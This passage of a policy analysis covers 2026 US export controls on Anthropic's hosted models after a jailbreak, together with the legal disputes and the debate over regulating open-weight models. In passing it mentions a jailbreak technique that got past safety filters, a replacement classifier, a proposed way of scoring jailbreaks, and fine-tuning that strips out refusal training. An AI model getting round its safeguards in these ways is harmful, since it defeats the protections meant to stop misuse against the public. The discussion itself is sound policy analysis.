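Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, came back first because officials knew who would be using it.

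Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

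In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, but set no criteria for doing so.

The company also proposed judging future jailbreaks by four questions: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's method would score very low on the first. With agreed scores, officials might have known on 12 June whether they had an emergency.

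The order produced one better filter. There is no public information on whether it also gave officials time to protect government systems. It interrupted defenders who were using the models. According to MeriTalk, a Congressional Research Service report found that the order also renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI. Satellite buyers reacted similarly to the 1999 rule, but 18 days is too short to show whether AI customers will leave.

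### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let officials require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in certain countries will get it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using this power against all foreigners.

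Both powers concern exports, but a customer who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

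The government could argue that distillation makes a model's answers equivalent to the model. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. This argument is strong when applied to the present rules but weaker when applied to what the rules should be, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering.

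Rozenshtein considers what else the department could have restricted. Weights fit the law best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Particular answers from the model might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. To justify blocking all foreign access for that reason, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

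In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items it already controls. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau needs new authority. This is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The bureau's November rule on data centres avoids much of the problem by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the computing service.

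Procedure was also in dispute. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

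No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### What to do about open weights

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models. A similar order against a model with published weights would bind its developer but not the people who already had copies, as the State Department found with the Liberator.

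Some writers therefore want to intervene where users still depend on a supplier. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. The R Street Institute notes that officials enforce export controls by tracking serial numbers and visiting sites, which they can do for hardware but not for a cloud service. Hosting companies are another possible chokepoint, because few people own enough chips to run a trillion-weight model themselves. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to act. Both approaches become less effective as smaller models improve, because anyone with a good home computer can run those models unobserved.

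Others want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review, and would apply these safeguards to open-weight models too. A temporary restriction suits a hosted model, which the company can switch back on, but for open weights it would have to come before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is harder for open weights because fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse, so the developer would have to remove the dangerous ability itself.

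Opponents of broad controls point to foreign models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models.

Some of the signatories profit from open models, but their argument is sound for any American model that is no more capable than Kimi or its successors. It does not apply to an open model that is well ahead of every foreign one, since publishing it would give attackers something new. The 2025 rule similarly tied its threshold for closed weights to the best published model.

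American officials have also talked about restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". American export controls can't stop a file that comes from China, so any restriction would have to apply to the Americans who download or host it.

### The unpublished framework

The US government's testing scheme reportedly excludes American open-weight models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that these models were exempt and that the White House had no plans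 to publish the framework.

If the report is right, the government reviews models that a company can still correct or withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can recall. The exemption makes sense as long as American open models are no more dangerous than foreign ones, but without a published rule, developers can't tell whether it would still apply to a more capable model.

The scheme is less voluntary for hosted models than the order suggests. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. In October Conner still could not determine whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which might also want to test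 them.
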